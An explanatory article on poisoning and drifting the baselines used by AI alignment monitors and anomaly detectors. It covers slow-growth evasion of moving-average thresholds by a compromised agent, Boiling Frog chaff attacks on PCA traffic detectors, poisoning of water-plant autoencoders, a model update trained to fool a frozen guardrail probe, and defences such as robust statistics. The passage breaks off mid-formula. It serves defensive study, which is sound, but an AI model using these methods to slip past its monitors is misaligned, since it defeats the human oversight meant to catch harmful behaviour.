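# Attacks on the baselines that AI alignment monitors compare against

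## What a monitor's baseline is and how it can be moved

An alignment monitor is a person, program or model that checks an AI system's behaviour and flags anything that looks wrong. For example, a reviewer might read a sample of conversations, a program might count the files a system opens, or a second AI model might read everything the first one writes. Developers run monitors because training does not guarantee that a model will behave as they intend, and because outsiders can trick a model that behaved well in testing.

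Most automatic monitors turn a piece of behaviour into a number, the score, and raise an alarm if it reaches a set level, the threshold. The score means little by itself. Four hundred web requests in a day would be strange for an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with software tools) that books meeting rooms, but ordinary for one that checks the links on a large website. Whoever sets the threshold therefore needs something to compare with, which is called the baseline. The comparison can be explicit, as when the score is today's count divided by last week's average, or implicit in a number that an engineer picked months ago after looking at harmless examples. Even a flat prohibition compares an action with a written list, although that list isn't computed from a stream of data that an attacker could alter.

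The method comes from intrusion detection, the branch of computer security that looks for break-ins. Slides from SRI, a Californian research institute, describe a system called NIDES that collected statistics on about 50 measures, such as processor use and the files a user worked with. It compared each user's current behaviour with their historical profile and flagged departures. It also updated the profile as the user's habits changed, which is sensible but causes most of the trouble with baselines.

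### Four kinds of baseline

The baseline most like the NIDES profile is a running record of an AI system's own past behaviour. Microsoft builds one for agents that hold accounts in its Entra identity service, and flags an agent that signs in far more often than usual or accesses resources it does not normally use. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), detecting slow change in an agent's decisions requires a baseline that persists across sessions, which current agent frameworks do not keep. Microsoft's record covers only sign-ins and access, not the wider range of decisions an agent makes.

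A trusted set is a small collection of examples that the defender believes to be clean. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied monitors that depend on one. Their monitor is a probe, a simple classifier that scores a prompt's harmfulness by reading a language model's internal activations while the model processes the prompt. They stored 1,000 harmless prompts in one part of the study and 5,000 in another, and set the threshold so that at most 1% of them would trigger the alarm.

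Human preference labels are a less obvious baseline. Each label records which of two model answers a rater preferred. Developers train a reward model on many of these labels to score new answers as the raters would. If a monitor is built on that reward model, its baseline for normal answers is what the raters preferred. For example, if raters shown two replies about a drug dose tend to choose the one that mentions a pharmacist, a reply that doesn't mention one will score lower, and the monitor may flag it.

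The last kind of baseline is data on public values. Suppose a developer asks a panel of people, recruited to represent a wider population, whether an assistant should help a user read a partner's private messages. If 80% of the panel say no but the model agrees to help in half of its test conversations, the monitor flags the gap.

The four baselines differ most in who can change them. An agent adds to its own running record whenever it acts. A trusted set changes only when someone edits it or supplies new items. Raters write preference labels, and survey data comes from members of the public or from accounts that pass for them.

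### Counting a monitor's mistakes

Take an invented monitor that reads 10,050 prompts in a day, 50 of them harmful.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Harmful prompts | 40 | 10 | 50 |

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful cases that it flags, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. The ten harmful prompts it missed are false negatives. Harmless prompts are so much more common that 100 of the day's 140 alarms are false, even with a 1% false-positive rate. This is why defenders often fix the false-positive rate first and accept whatever true-positive rate comes with it. Raising the threshold can lower either rate but can't increase it.

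Published monitors for agents differ considerably in this trade-off. *SafetyDrift* (2026) presents one that predicts an agent's safety violations a few steps before they happen, with a true-positive rate of 94.7% and a false-positive rate of 11.8%. At that false-positive rate, 10,000 harmless tasks would produce 1,180 false alarms.

Researchers often summarize a monitor's quality with one number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 means every harmful case scores above every harmless one. The AUROC does not depend on the threshold. If every score rises by ten points, the order of the cases and the AUROC stay the same, but many harmless cases may now score above the threshold.

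In 18 comparisons, Shire and Kim kept a probe and its threshold fixed and replaced the underlying language model with an updated version. The false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% in the worst case, but the AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. A defender who rechecked only the AUROC would have missed this increase. They could also miss an attack that moves a baseline, since it can preserve the ordering of good and bad behaviour and change only where the threshold falls between them.

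### What an attacker can change

Someone who wants bad behaviour to pass can change the behaviour, the model that the monitor watches, or the baseline.

Changing the monitored behaviour is called evasion. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues, 2018) defines it as an attack in which the attacker adjusts malicious inputs while the system is in use and has no influence over its training data. For example, a spammer can evade a filter by misspelling a telltale word, which leaves the filter unchanged.

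An attacker needs more access to change the watched model. Shire and Kim tested an attacker who produces the update to a language model and trains it so that one category of harmful prompts scores lower on the frozen probe. The attack worked on one of the three categories they tried, in three of five runs, and two checks that require no newly labelled examples did not detect it. Another check, on labelled harmful prompts that the defender had held back, detected it, but Shire and Kim designed that check after seeing the attack's results. A model can also have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Until the trigger occurs, the model's recorded behaviour shows nothing unusual, so a behavioural baseline is little help.

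In baseline poisoning, the attacker alters the data from which the defender builds the baseline. The attacker doesn't have to disguise the harmful act or change the model. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a travel agent that learns from user ratings. A network of automated accounts gives the agent five stars when it picks a scam provider and one star when it picks a legitimate one, until it prefers the scam. One defence the paper proposes is to compare incoming ratings with a baseline of earlier ratings, which should catch a sudden flood of fake ones. But if the earlier ratings come from the same open channel, a patient attacker can manipulate those too.

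Evasion and poisoning can be hard to tell apart because a single act may do both. A useful test is to replay the final harmful act against the original baseline. If the act still passes, the attacker has evaded the monitor. If it passes only against the later baseline, and the attacker caused the change, the attacker has poisoned the baseline.

### The vocabulary of computer security

Security researchers made much the same distinction twenty years ago. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) called an attack "causative" if it influences the data a detector learns from, and "exploratory" if it leaves the learning alone and looks for weaknesses by probing the detector or analysing it offline. Baseline poisoning is causative, and evasion is exploratory. An attacker who retrains the watched model has no natural place in this scheme, which grew out of detectors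 for network traffic and email, where there was no such model to retrain.

Their other main distinction is between integrity attacks, which make the detector miss intrusions, and availability attacks, which cause so many errors that the detector becomes unusable. In the 2006 paper, those errors can be false positives or false negatives, but *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) ties availability attacks more closely to false positives. Both papers also separate targeted attacks, which aim at one case, from indiscriminate ones.

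The 2010 paper illustrates the categories with a spam filter that retrains on incoming mail. In a causative integrity attack, the spammer first sends innocent messages that use the same words as the planned advertisement. The filter learns that those words are harmless and lets the advertisement through. In a causative availability attack, the spammer mixes ordinary words into obvious spam. The filter learns to associate those words with spam and starts blocking the recipient's legitimate mail.

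False alarms can be as harmful as missed intrusions. Barreno and colleagues pointed out in 2006 that an attacker may cause false alarms so that administrators switch the detector off, after which every intrusion gets through.

### A worked example

Even a baseline that is a simple average, with no machine learning, is open to a causative attack. Suppose an agent has for some time made 100 requests a day to services outside its company's network. The monitor divides each day's count by the mean of the previous ten days and sounds an alarm if the ratio reaches 1.5. If an attacker takes control of the agent and doubles its requests overnight, the ratio is 2 and the alarm sounds at once.

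Suppose instead that the attacker raises the number by 5% a day. The last column of the table shows what the ratio would have been if the defender had frozen the baseline at 100.

| Day | Requests | Mean of previous ten days | Ratio to that mean | Ratio to a frozen 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 100 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 128 | 105 | 1.21 | 1.28 |
| 9 | 155 | 120 | 1.29 | 1.55 |
| 15 | 208 | 161 | 1.30 | 2.08 |
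| 30 | 432 | 334 | 1.30 | 4.32 |

With the moving baseline the alarm never sounds. The number of requests doubles in about 15 days and passes four times its old level within a month, yet the ratio climbs to about 1.3 and stays there. The arithmetic is short. Once growth has been steady for ten days, yesterday's count is today's divided by 1.05, the count from the day before is today's divided by 1.05², and so on. The ratio is then

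$$\frac{10}{1.05^{-1}+1.05^{-2}+\dots+1.05^{-10}} \approx 1.30.$$

Today's count cancels out, so the ratio depends only on the growth rate and the length of the window. It is the same at 200 requests as at 20,000. With this window and threshold, the monitor does not detect steady growth below about 8% a day, however long the attacker keeps it up. With the frozen baseline, it would have raised an alarm on day 9.

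The attacker only had to control the agent, because the baseline records the agent's conduct. The attacker never touched the monitor, its settings or its stored data. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) used the same slow approach, with increases of 5% a week, against a detector for network traffic.

### Stale baselines and led ones

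Freezing the baseline stops an attacker from moving it, but it also causes false alarms when legitimate activity changes. The agent's requests might have grown because the company won more customers. Such gradual change is called drift, and staff cannot tell from the counts alone whether it is innocent or caused by an attacker. If legitimate requests settle at 160 a day, a baseline frozen at 100 will trigger an alarm every day from then on, and staff will soon stop reading the alerts.

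Freezing a baseline assumes stationarity, meaning that future data will come from the same distribution as past data. Barreno and colleagues noted in 2010 that real data often breaks this assumption even without an attacker, and that an attacker with some control over the data can break it easily. In Shire and Kim's experiments, the data changed because the language model was updated, with no attack involved. The false-positive rate at the frozen threshold at least doubled in 10 of the 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. In that one, an update from version 0.1 to version 0.2 of the openly available model Mistral-7B-Instruct, the probe also caught far fewer harmful prompts, 36.5% instead of 73.8%. How often such shifts happen in general is less clear, because 8 of the 11 large shifts came from a group made up mostly of updates that turn a raw model into an assistant, and that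 group also differed from the other group of updates in its data.

A change of deployment alone can make an alarm threshold unreliable. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested a language model that grades AI-written clinical notes out of 10, with an alarm for any note below 10. More than nine in ten of the clean notes used in development scored 10. But the alarm flagged 44.2% of real notes with no recorded errors, with rates from 30% to 71% across three note-writing products. A lower cut-off reduced false alarms to 5.2%, but choosing that cut-off requires a set of clean notes from each new deployment.

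Defenders therefore update their baselines, which gives attackers a chance to influence them. As Barreno and colleagues observed in 2006, a detector that keeps learning is designed to change, so an adversary can try to shape the change, and gradual attempts may be hard to detect. They also noted that the more a detector relies on its designers' prior beliefs, the less an attacker can influence it, but the less it can adapt to legitimate change. Human review does not remove the problem. In Microsoft's service, marking an alarm as false also tells the system to avoid flagging similar activity, so an attacker who fools an administrator into doing this moves the baseline.

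Some approaches fall between the two extremes. Shire and Kim kept their stored prompts fixed but scored them again after each update and reset the threshold, which brought the false-positive rate back to its target in all nine comparisons of their first group. This method adjusts to changes in the model without learning from live traffic, but it depends entirely on the stored prompts being clean. Barreno and colleagues suggested in 2006 that defenders keep a separate test set of known intrusions and run it after each round of retraining, since a detector that suddenly misses many of them may have learned from poisoned data. The test set must be inaccessible to the attacker, and it can reveal lost detection only for the kinds of harm the defender thought to include.

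## Slow poisoning of a network traffic detector

The traffic detector that Rubinstein and colleagues attacked in 2008 monitors a backbone network, the high-capacity links that carry an internet provider's traffic between cities. It is mainly meant to catch denial-of-service attacks, in which someone floods a service with so much traffic that it fails. A backbone link carries traffic for many senders and receivers at once, so a flood aimed at one victim can be hard to distinguish from the link's normal variation. Comparing each link's traffic with its own average is therefore not enough to catch these attacks.

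Rubinstein and colleagues used recorded traffic from Abilene, an academic backbone network in the United States with 12 sites. The network had 54 one-way links: two for each of the 15 connections between sites, plus one into and one out of the network at each site. The recordings gave the average volume on each link over every five-minute interval, or 2,016 measurements per link each week. A flow is all the traffic that shares an entry site and an exit site, and Abilene had 144 flows. The detector sees only the total volume on each link, but it can detect a surge in one flow because the volume rises on every link along that flow's route.

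### How the detector learns normal traffic

The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method that finds the main ways in which many quantities vary together. Traffic on the 54 links doesn't vary independently. In the morning, for example, many of them get busier at the same time. Picture each five-minute measurement as a point in a space with 54 axes, one for each link. Training on a week of data then takes four steps:

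1. Subtract each link's weekly average, which leaves only the variation around it.
2. Find the direction in which the points spread out most. This is the first principal component.
3. Find the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, then the next one at right angles to both, and stop after four.
4. Treat any mixture of the four directions as normal traffic.

If $\bar{Y}$ is the table of measurements after step 1, the direction numbered $k$ is

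$$v_k=\arg\max_{\|w\|=1}\Big\|\bar{Y}\Big(I-\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}v_iv_i^{\top}\Big)w\Big\|.$$

The bracket removes whatever the earlier directions already account for, and the remaining length measures the spread along $w$. Four directions capture most of the variance in traffic across Abilene's 54 links.

The detector splits each new measurement into a part that lies along the four directions and a remainder, the residual. It raises an alarm if the squared length of the residual exceeds a threshold. The threshold is calculated from the training data with a formula called the Q-statistic, which assumes that the errors follow a bell curve. A flood along one flow usually changes the traffic on the links in a pattern that the four directions don't cover, so it leaves a large residual.

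The baseline here consists of the four directions and the threshold. Operators retrain such a detector regularly because traffic patterns change, and Rubinstein and colleagues assumed weekly retraining. Each week's directions are computed from the previous week's measurements, excluding any that the detector flagged.

### Turning the learned directions

In the attack described in *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), the attacker needs to control a router or some customers' machines at the site where the flood will enter. The attacker can then send harmless extra traffic, known as chaff, along the route the flood will take, but cannot delay or delete other people's traffic or falsify the reported link volumes.

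The attacker has to vary the amount of chaff, because step 1 of the training subtracts the average and would remove any constant amount added every five minutes. PCA directions are selected by variance, so chaff that rises and falls along one flow can make that flow look like one of the network's main patterns. The learned directions then turn towards that flow. When the flood comes, more of it lies along directions that count as normal, so less is left over.

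A small invented example shows the size of the effect. Traffic on two links rises and falls together, the detector keeps a single direction, and the attacker's flow crosses only the first link. On clean data, the learned direction is the diagonal, at 45° to the attacker's axis. If normal traffic has variance $V$ along the diagonal and the attacker adds independent chaff with variance $C$, the angle $\theta$ between the learned direction and the attacker's axis satisfies $\tan 2\theta = V/C$. A flood of size $\delta$ then leaves a squared residual of $\delta^2\sin^2\theta$.

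| Chaff variance as a multiple of normal variance | Angle to the attacker's axis | Share of the flood's squared size left over |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45° | 50% |
| 0.5 | 32° | 28% |
| 1 | 22.5° | 15% |
| 2 | 13° | 5% |

The detector also recalculates its threshold from the poisoned week, which helps the attacker a second time. In the two-link case, chaff makes the residuals in the training data larger, so the threshold rises while the flood's residual falls.

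### One week of chaff

In the simplest version of the attack, Rubinstein and colleagues added chaff to one week of recorded traffic, trained the detector on it and tested it on floods in the following week. They compared attackers who knew different amounts about the network. The least informed attacker adds a fixed amount of chaff at random moments. A better informed one can read the current volume on the entry link and adds chaff only when the link is busier than usual, adding more the busier it is. This works better because the variance of a sum includes twice the covariance of its parts, so chaff that rises with the existing traffic adds more variance than the same chaff sent at random. The 2009 paper also modelled an attacker who knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and can inject chaff anywhere. It calls these powers unrealistic and includes them to find the limits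 of the method.

On clean data, the detector's false-negative rate was 4%. The attacker who could read the entry link doubled that rate by increasing traffic on the links along the chosen flow by an average of 4%. An average increase of 10% raised the false-negative rate to 24%. Keeping more than four directions did not help, which is unsurprising because each extra direction enlarges the region that counts as normal.

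A defender who looks only at the network-wide average of 4% would miss weak spots that existed before any attack. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010), a thesis that covers the same study, reports results for each flow over 24 weeks. The two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles had consistently small residuals even without chaff, so an attacker who could choose a route would do well to start with one of them.

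The poisoning also did more than misplace the detector's threshold. Nelson plotted the detector's true-positive rate against its false-positive rate at every possible threshold, a graph known as a ROC curve, and 10% chaff made the whole curve much worse. Resetting the threshold restored the false-positive rate of Shire and Kim's probe, but it cannot repair the poisoned traffic detector, because the poisoning has mixed up how the detector ranks harmful and harmless cases. The 2009 paper found that with moderate amounts of chaff, the detector began to approach random guessing.

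### Several weeks of chaff

A sudden rise of 10% on a few links might attract attention. Rubinstein and colleagues therefore tested a slower attack called Boiling Frog, after the folk tale about a frog that stays in water as it gradually heats up. When the attacker increased traffic volume by 5% each week for three weeks, the chance of evading detection reached 50%, about twice that of the one-week attack with a 10% increase.

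Nelson compared four schedules, which increased the amount of chaff by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% a week. The two fastest raised the false-negative rate substantially within a few weeks. The two slowest took many weeks to do the same but were harder to notice. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* (2009) describes the trade-off: a slower attack takes moderately longer but needs much less chaff.

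An attacker who adds chaff gradually needs less of it because the training data is cleaned every week. If the attacker sends all the chaff in one week, a detector trained on clean data flags the largest bursts and removes them from the next training set. Those bursts would have turned the directions most, so the attacker has to send more chaff to make up for the loss. A patient attacker starts with bursts small enough to pass, so most of the chaff stays in the training data and turns the directions a little. The same kind of burst then leaves a smaller residual, and the attacker can send a slightly larger one the next week without having it removed. In the two-link case, after a week of chaff with half the normal variance, the next week's bursts can be about a third larger and leave the same residual.

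The detector trains each week on only the previous week's traffic, so old chaff soon drops out of the data. Only the detector's tolerance carries over, and it determines what enters the next training set. The attacker therefore can't stop early, because after a single week without chaff the detector would train on clean traffic and the directions would shift back. A longer training window would make each week's chaff count for less but would also keep it in the data for longer. For simpler baselines, such as a running average, researchers have derived formal limits on how far an attacker can shift them in a given time.

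### The ANTIDOTE defence

An attacker can easily steer PCA because it relies on variance, which squares every deviation and so gives a few extreme measurements great weight. For example, the readings 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 have a variance of 2. If the last reading becomes 60, the variance rises to about 409. The median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the readings from their own median, is 1 in both cases.

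ANTIDOTE, the defence that Rubinstein and colleagues built in 2009, applies this idea to the choice of directions. It replaces PCA with PCA-GRID, an existing algorithm that looks for the directions with the greatest median absolute deviation instead of the greatest variance. A few bursts of chaff, however large, then have little influence on which directions it chooses.

Switching to PCA-GRID also required a new threshold, because large residuals were more common than under the bell curve assumed in the Q-statistic. ANTIDOTE instead sets the threshold by fitting a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Nelson shows that the two rules give nearly the same threshold with ordinary PCA, but that with PCA-GRID the Q-statistic would have flagged too much normal traffic to be usable.

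On clean data, the new detector performed about as well as ordinary PCA, and Rubinstein and colleagues describe the change in its error rates as insignificant. It kept most of its accuracy under attack, and at 10% chaff its ROC curve was only slightly worse than on clean data. It also rejected more of the contaminated training data than PCA did and protected nearly all of the 144 flows. *Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019), a later account of the study, adds that the new detector had a much lower false-positive rate than PCA when both were poisoned.

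This protection works only if the attacker hasn't altered most of the data. In the example of five readings, an attacker who changes three of them controls the median. On Abilene, the realistic attacker could add traffic to only one of the 144 flows and could not remove anyone else's. An AI agent under an attacker's control can distort the data much more, because it produces its entire activity record. In the earlier example, the agent's requests grow by 5% a day. If the monitor compared each day's count with the median of the previous ten days instead of the mean, the ratio would settle at about 1.31 instead of 1.30, still too low to trigger the alarm at 1.5.

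### Neural detectors in a water plant

PCA can be unreliable even without an attacker. In *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, Ringberg, Soule and colleagues (2007) found it difficult to tune on traffic from Abilene and from Geant, a European backbone, and showed that an ordinary routing failure can distort what it learns as normal. The Boiling Frog attack may therefore have succeeded because of PCA's weaknesses, and might fail against a better detector that retrains in the same way.

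*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) tested this on industrial control systems, the computers that run physical processes such as water treatment. A sensor reports the water level in a tank, and a controller opens valves or starts pumps in response. An attacker who falsifies the reported level can make the controller overflow the tank or run it dry.

Their detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses readings into a summary and then tries to reconstruct the originals. Training on normal data makes it good at reconstructing normal readings, so a large reconstruction error suggests an attack. PCA works similarly, with the four directions as the summary and the residual as the error, but a neural network can also capture nonlinear relationships.

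The attacker in this study knew everything about the detector, including its internal settings and retraining schedule. But the attacker had to send the same false readings to the controller and the detector, and only readings that raised no alarm went into the retraining data. Kravchik and Shabtai searched for effective poison in two ways. Interpolation moves the false readings step by step from values that the detector accepts towards the intended attack, taking smaller steps whenever an alarm sounds. Back-gradient optimization works backwards through the network's training to estimate how each change in the poison would alter the trained detector.

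Both methods had limited success on artificial wave-shaped signals. For a single signal that ranged from −1 to 1, they could hide a false increase of up to 0.4, but an increase that large took more poison than there was original training data. When the detector read the signal in short overlapping windows, as real detectors usually do, neither method could hide a significant attack at the top of the wave, where the false reading has to exceed anything in the normal data.

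The main test used recordings from SWaT, a small working model of a water-treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The recordings cover seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks. Kravchik and Shabtai selected ten attacks that falsified sensor readings. Neither method hid any of them at full size. Most of these attacks pushed a sensor reading far outside its usual range. For example, one set a water level to 1.81 on a scale where the highest value in training was 1.

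Kravchik and Shabtai then shrank the attacks, and four of the ten got through. Three of those failed again once the detector also modelled two related sensors. The fourth had needed no poisoning because its error was already below the threshold of 0.2. At a threshold of 0.1, the detector caught it, and neither method could poison the detector into accepting it. They concluded that such detectors cannot easily be manipulated. They suggested that one reason is that water level and water flow depend on each other, so a false value for one conflicts with the true value of the other. Another possible reason is that their network was small, which left little room to adjust it for the attack without worsening its results on normal data.

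### The same methods in a different test

A year later, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021) got quite different results in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*. They used the same two ways of generating poison on the same plant and hid most of the seven attacks they tried. Each attack falsified a water level, and the attacker controlled only one sensor. The table shows how many of the seven succeeded. The window length is the number of consecutive readings that the detector reconstructs together.

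| Window length | Hidden by interpolation | Hidden by back-gradient optimization |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| 10 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| 20 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| 30 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |

The obvious explanations for the reversal, different detector settings and different attack sizes, don't account for it. For two of the attacks, both papers modelled the same four signals and used a threshold of 0.2 and a window of two readings. The 2020 poisoning attempts failed to hide even shrunken versions of these attacks, whereas in 2021 one or two poison samples were enough to hide much larger ones.

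Three other differences probably matter more. In 2020 the target was the recorded attack itself, including the rest of the plant's reaction to the false readings. For the attacked sensor, those recordings contain only the false values, so for the 2021 paper Kravchik and colleagues recreated each attack by altering a stretch of the normal training data. The other sensors in that stretch kept their normal readings, so the attacker had much less to hide from the detector.

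The retraining method also changed. In 2020, the poison was added to a training set ten times as long as the attack. In 2021, the detector continued training from its existing state on the new poison and only the last part of the old data, which probably gave recent readings more influence.

The last difference is the size of the false values. The 2021 network could not output a value above 1, on a scale where normal data ran from −0.5 to 0.5. If both papers scaled the data by the same minimum and maximum, the water level of 1.81 from the 2020 test would be 1.31 on the 2021 scale. The network's output could never come within 0.2 of that, so no amount of poison would have hidden it.

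None of the experiments varied these conditions one at a time, so nobody knows how much each contributed. The 2021 results undermine the general claim that neural detectors of this kind resist poisoning, but not the narrower 2020 finding that the attacks recorded at the plant were too large and disruptive to hide with these methods.

### When the plant reacts to the poison

An altered recording doesn't show how a real plant would react to an attack. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) extended the work to the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard computer simulation of a chemical plant. Its controllers respond to every false reading, which changes the other sensors' readings and can reveal the poisoning. The poisoning could also shut the plant down too early, and the same attack might cause a shutdown at one moment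 but not at another.

To account for the plant's reactions to false readings, Kravchik and colleagues trained two further models for the attacker. One predicted how the other sensors would respond to a false reading, and the other predicted whether the plant would shut down. Interpolation was the only poisoning method stable enough to use here. All four of their attacks succeeded after 4 to 11 poison samples. Without poison, each attack had set off between 73 and 349 alerts. After poisoning, three set off none, and the fourth set off alerts only immediately before the shutdown, too late to be useful. The plant's reactions therefore made the attack much more laborious but did not prevent it.

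All of these attackers knew the detector in detail. When Kravchik and colleagues withheld some of that knowledge in tests on artificial signals, the attacks became less reliable. Poison designed for one training algorithm worked in 40% of cases against a detector trained with a second algorithm and in 28% against a third. Poison designed for short windows usually worked on longer ones, but rarely the other way round. The poison failed every time against a different type of neural network, although it reduced that network's error on the attack by a comparable amount. An attacker with more time or a smaller target might still have succeeded, so keeping the detector's design secret helps but is a weak defence by itself.

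### Making the attack more expensive

The 2021 and 2022 papers test the same three defences. The simplest is to lower the threshold, which forces the attacker to poison the detector in smaller steps. When the threshold was 0.1 instead of 0.2, attacks needed more samples and many attacks failed. On the water-plant data, the threshold could go down to 0.05, a quarter of the original setting, without causing false alarms. A defender would have less room to lower it in a system whose normal behaviour varies more.

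Longer windows also help, because the false readings must fit a longer stretch of the signal. Moving from single readings to windows of 40 only slightly reduced the detector's F1 score (which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct), from 0.846 to 0.824. However, interpolation still hid six of the seven attacks at a window length of 30, as the table above shows.

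The third defence runs two detectors side by side, one with short windows and one with long, and accepts an alarm from either, so the poison has to mislead both at once. In a test on artificial signals, hiding an attack of size 0.5 took 8 poisoned samples against the short-window detector alone, 5 against the long-window one, and 62 against the pair. The attack still succeeded, but a longer campaign gives a human operator more time to notice it, and natural changes in the plant can undo part of the attacker's work.

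Each of these defences leaves the retraining loop in place, as do some self-updating detectors from 2026. The limit on the network's output, however, does not depend on the data. Kravchik and colleagues found that, on artificial signals, an attacker with unlimited time could make the detector accept any attack that this limit did not rule out.

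## How far an attacker can move a running average

Some attacks on the traffic and water-plant detectors succeeded and others failed, so they don't show how far a patient attacker can push a baseline in general. That question has an exact answer for one very simple detector.

The detector treats each example as a point in space, with one axis per measurement, and centres a ball of fixed radius *r* on the average of the normal examples. It accepts new points inside the ball and raises an alarm for the rest. Each accepted point enters the average, so the ball moves slightly towards it. In *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner*, Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) credit the first analysis of this detector to Nelson in 2005 and to Nelson and Joseph in 2006, and explain that the question arose in designing virus and intrusion detectors.

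Suppose the attacker wants the detector to accept a harmful point 4*r* from the centre. The centre has to move 3*r* towards the harmful point to put it on the edge of the ball. The attacker can send new points but can't alter or delete stored ones. The detector discards anything outside the ball, and a point near the centre hardly moves the centre, so the best place for a poison point is on the edge of the ball, in the direction of the harmful point. This shifts the ball slightly, so the next poison point can go slightly further out.

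*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) assumes that the attacker knows where the centre is at every step. Anyone who can observe the same ordinary traffic can estimate the average, so this assumption is more realistic than it sounds.

### Remembering everything

If the detector never discards data, the centre is the average of every point it has accepted. With *n* clean points in memory, the first poison point is one of *n* + 1 and moves the centre by *r*/(*n* + 1). The next moves it by *r*/(*n* + 2), and so on. After *m* poison points the total shift is

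$$\frac{r}{n+1}+\frac{r}{n+2}+\dots+\frac{r}{n+m}\approx r\ln\left(1+\frac{m}{n}\right).$$

The attacker therefore needs about $n(e^{s/r}-1)$ points to move the centre a distance *s*. Nelson and Joseph proved this exponential growth in *Bounding an Attack's Complexity for a Simple Learning Model* (2006), and Kloft and Laskov give another proof. The number grows so quickly because the attacker's earlier points stay in the average, so each new point moves it less. Each further radius of movement multiplies the number of points in memory by about 2.7.

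Retraining in batches also limits the attacker's speed. If the detector updates once a week, every point it accepts that week lies within *r* of the old centre, so the new average does too, however many poisoned points the attacker adds. A shift of 3*r* takes at least four weeks, and the attacker has to spread the poisoning over that time, as in the Boiling Frog attack.

A detector with a perfect memory adapts to legitimate change no faster than to an attack. Suppose it has stored 100,000 requests when its users' habits change permanently. It needs another 100,000 requests to move its centre halfway to the new average. Kloft and Laskov conclude that remembering everything defeats the purpose of an updating detector.

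### Keeping a fixed window

The usual alternative is to keep a fixed number of points, *n*, and discard one whenever a new one arrives. In the simplest version, the detector stores only the centre *c* and gives each accepted point *x* a weight of 1/*n*:

$$c_{\text{new}}=c+\frac{x-c}{n}.$$

This is equivalent to dropping a point that sits exactly at the average. Each poison point on the edge of the ball moves the centre by *r*/*n*, no matter how many came before it. The attacker needs *ns*/*r* points to move the centre a distance *s*, so the number of points grows in proportion to the distance.

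| Shift of the centre | Poison points, everything kept | Poison points, fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1*r* | 105 | 100 |
| 1*r* | 1,720 | 1,000 |
| 2*r* | 6,390 | 2,000 |
| 3*r* | 19,100 | 3,000 |
| 5*r* | 147,000 | 5,000 |

The table assumes *n* = 1,000 and an attacker who sends all of the data. Forgetting means the attacker needs far less data to reach a distant target, but it makes almost no difference for a target just outside the ball, and many real targets are close. A larger window proportionally increases the data the attacker needs, but also slows the detector's response to legitimate change.

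### Choosing which point to drop

A detector that stores its individual points can choose which one to discard. Discarding one at random hinders the attacker as much, on average, as discarding the mean, because a randomly chosen point lies, on average, at the mean.

An ordinary moving average drops the oldest point. Kloft and Laskov treat this rule much like dropping the mean, since the attacker knows in advance which point will go, and the number of poison points needed does still grow linearly with the distance. But the attacker needs fewer of them, because the oldest points are the furthest behind the moving centre, so removing them also pulls it forward. Once poison fills the window, the centre moves about 2*r* for every *n* points instead of *r*. With a window of 1,000, a shift of 3*r* takes only about 1,670 poison points.

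A more promising idea is to drop the stored point nearest to the new one. The window then keeps its variety, and similar poison points mostly replace one another. The attacker gains only the distance between the new point and the one it replaces, so they have to look for positions where that distance is large.

Kloft and Laskov simulated this rule with 100 stored points and 500 poison points, in spaces of 2 to 100 dimensions. The centre still moved at a steady rate, so the number of poison points needed again grew linearly with the distance. The attack was slow in two dimensions but sped up as the number of dimensions grew. In high dimensions the rule was less secure than simply dropping the average, because points in a high-dimensional space tend to be far even from their nearest neighbours. Kloft and Laskov roughly estimated that the gain from one replacement is proportional to $n^{-1/d}$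 for *n* stored points in *d* dimensions. For 100 points, this factor is 0.1 in two dimensions and 0.95 in a hundred.

### When the attacker sends only part of the data

None of these rules stops an attacker who supplies all the data and has enough time. In practice, a detector usually also receives normal data, which pulls the centre back.

Suppose a share *v* of the incoming points are poison, and the rest are normal points whose average stays at the original centre. With a fixed window, each poison point pushes the centre forward by *r*/*n*. Each normal point pulls it back, on average by 1/*n* of the distance it has already moved. The further the centre has moved, the stronger the pull, until the two effects balance:

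$$v\,r=(1-v)\,s,\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=r\,\frac{v}{1-v}.$$

The fraction *v*/(1 − *v*) is the number of poison points per normal point. The limit is 0.11*r* if the attacker sends 10% of the data, 0.25*r* at 20% and *r* at 50%. If the target requires a shift larger than this limit, the average centre never moves far enough, however long the attack lasts.

Kloft and Laskov proved this for the rule that drops the average. They also calculated how quickly the centre approaches its limit. After *i* points of both kinds, the expected shift is

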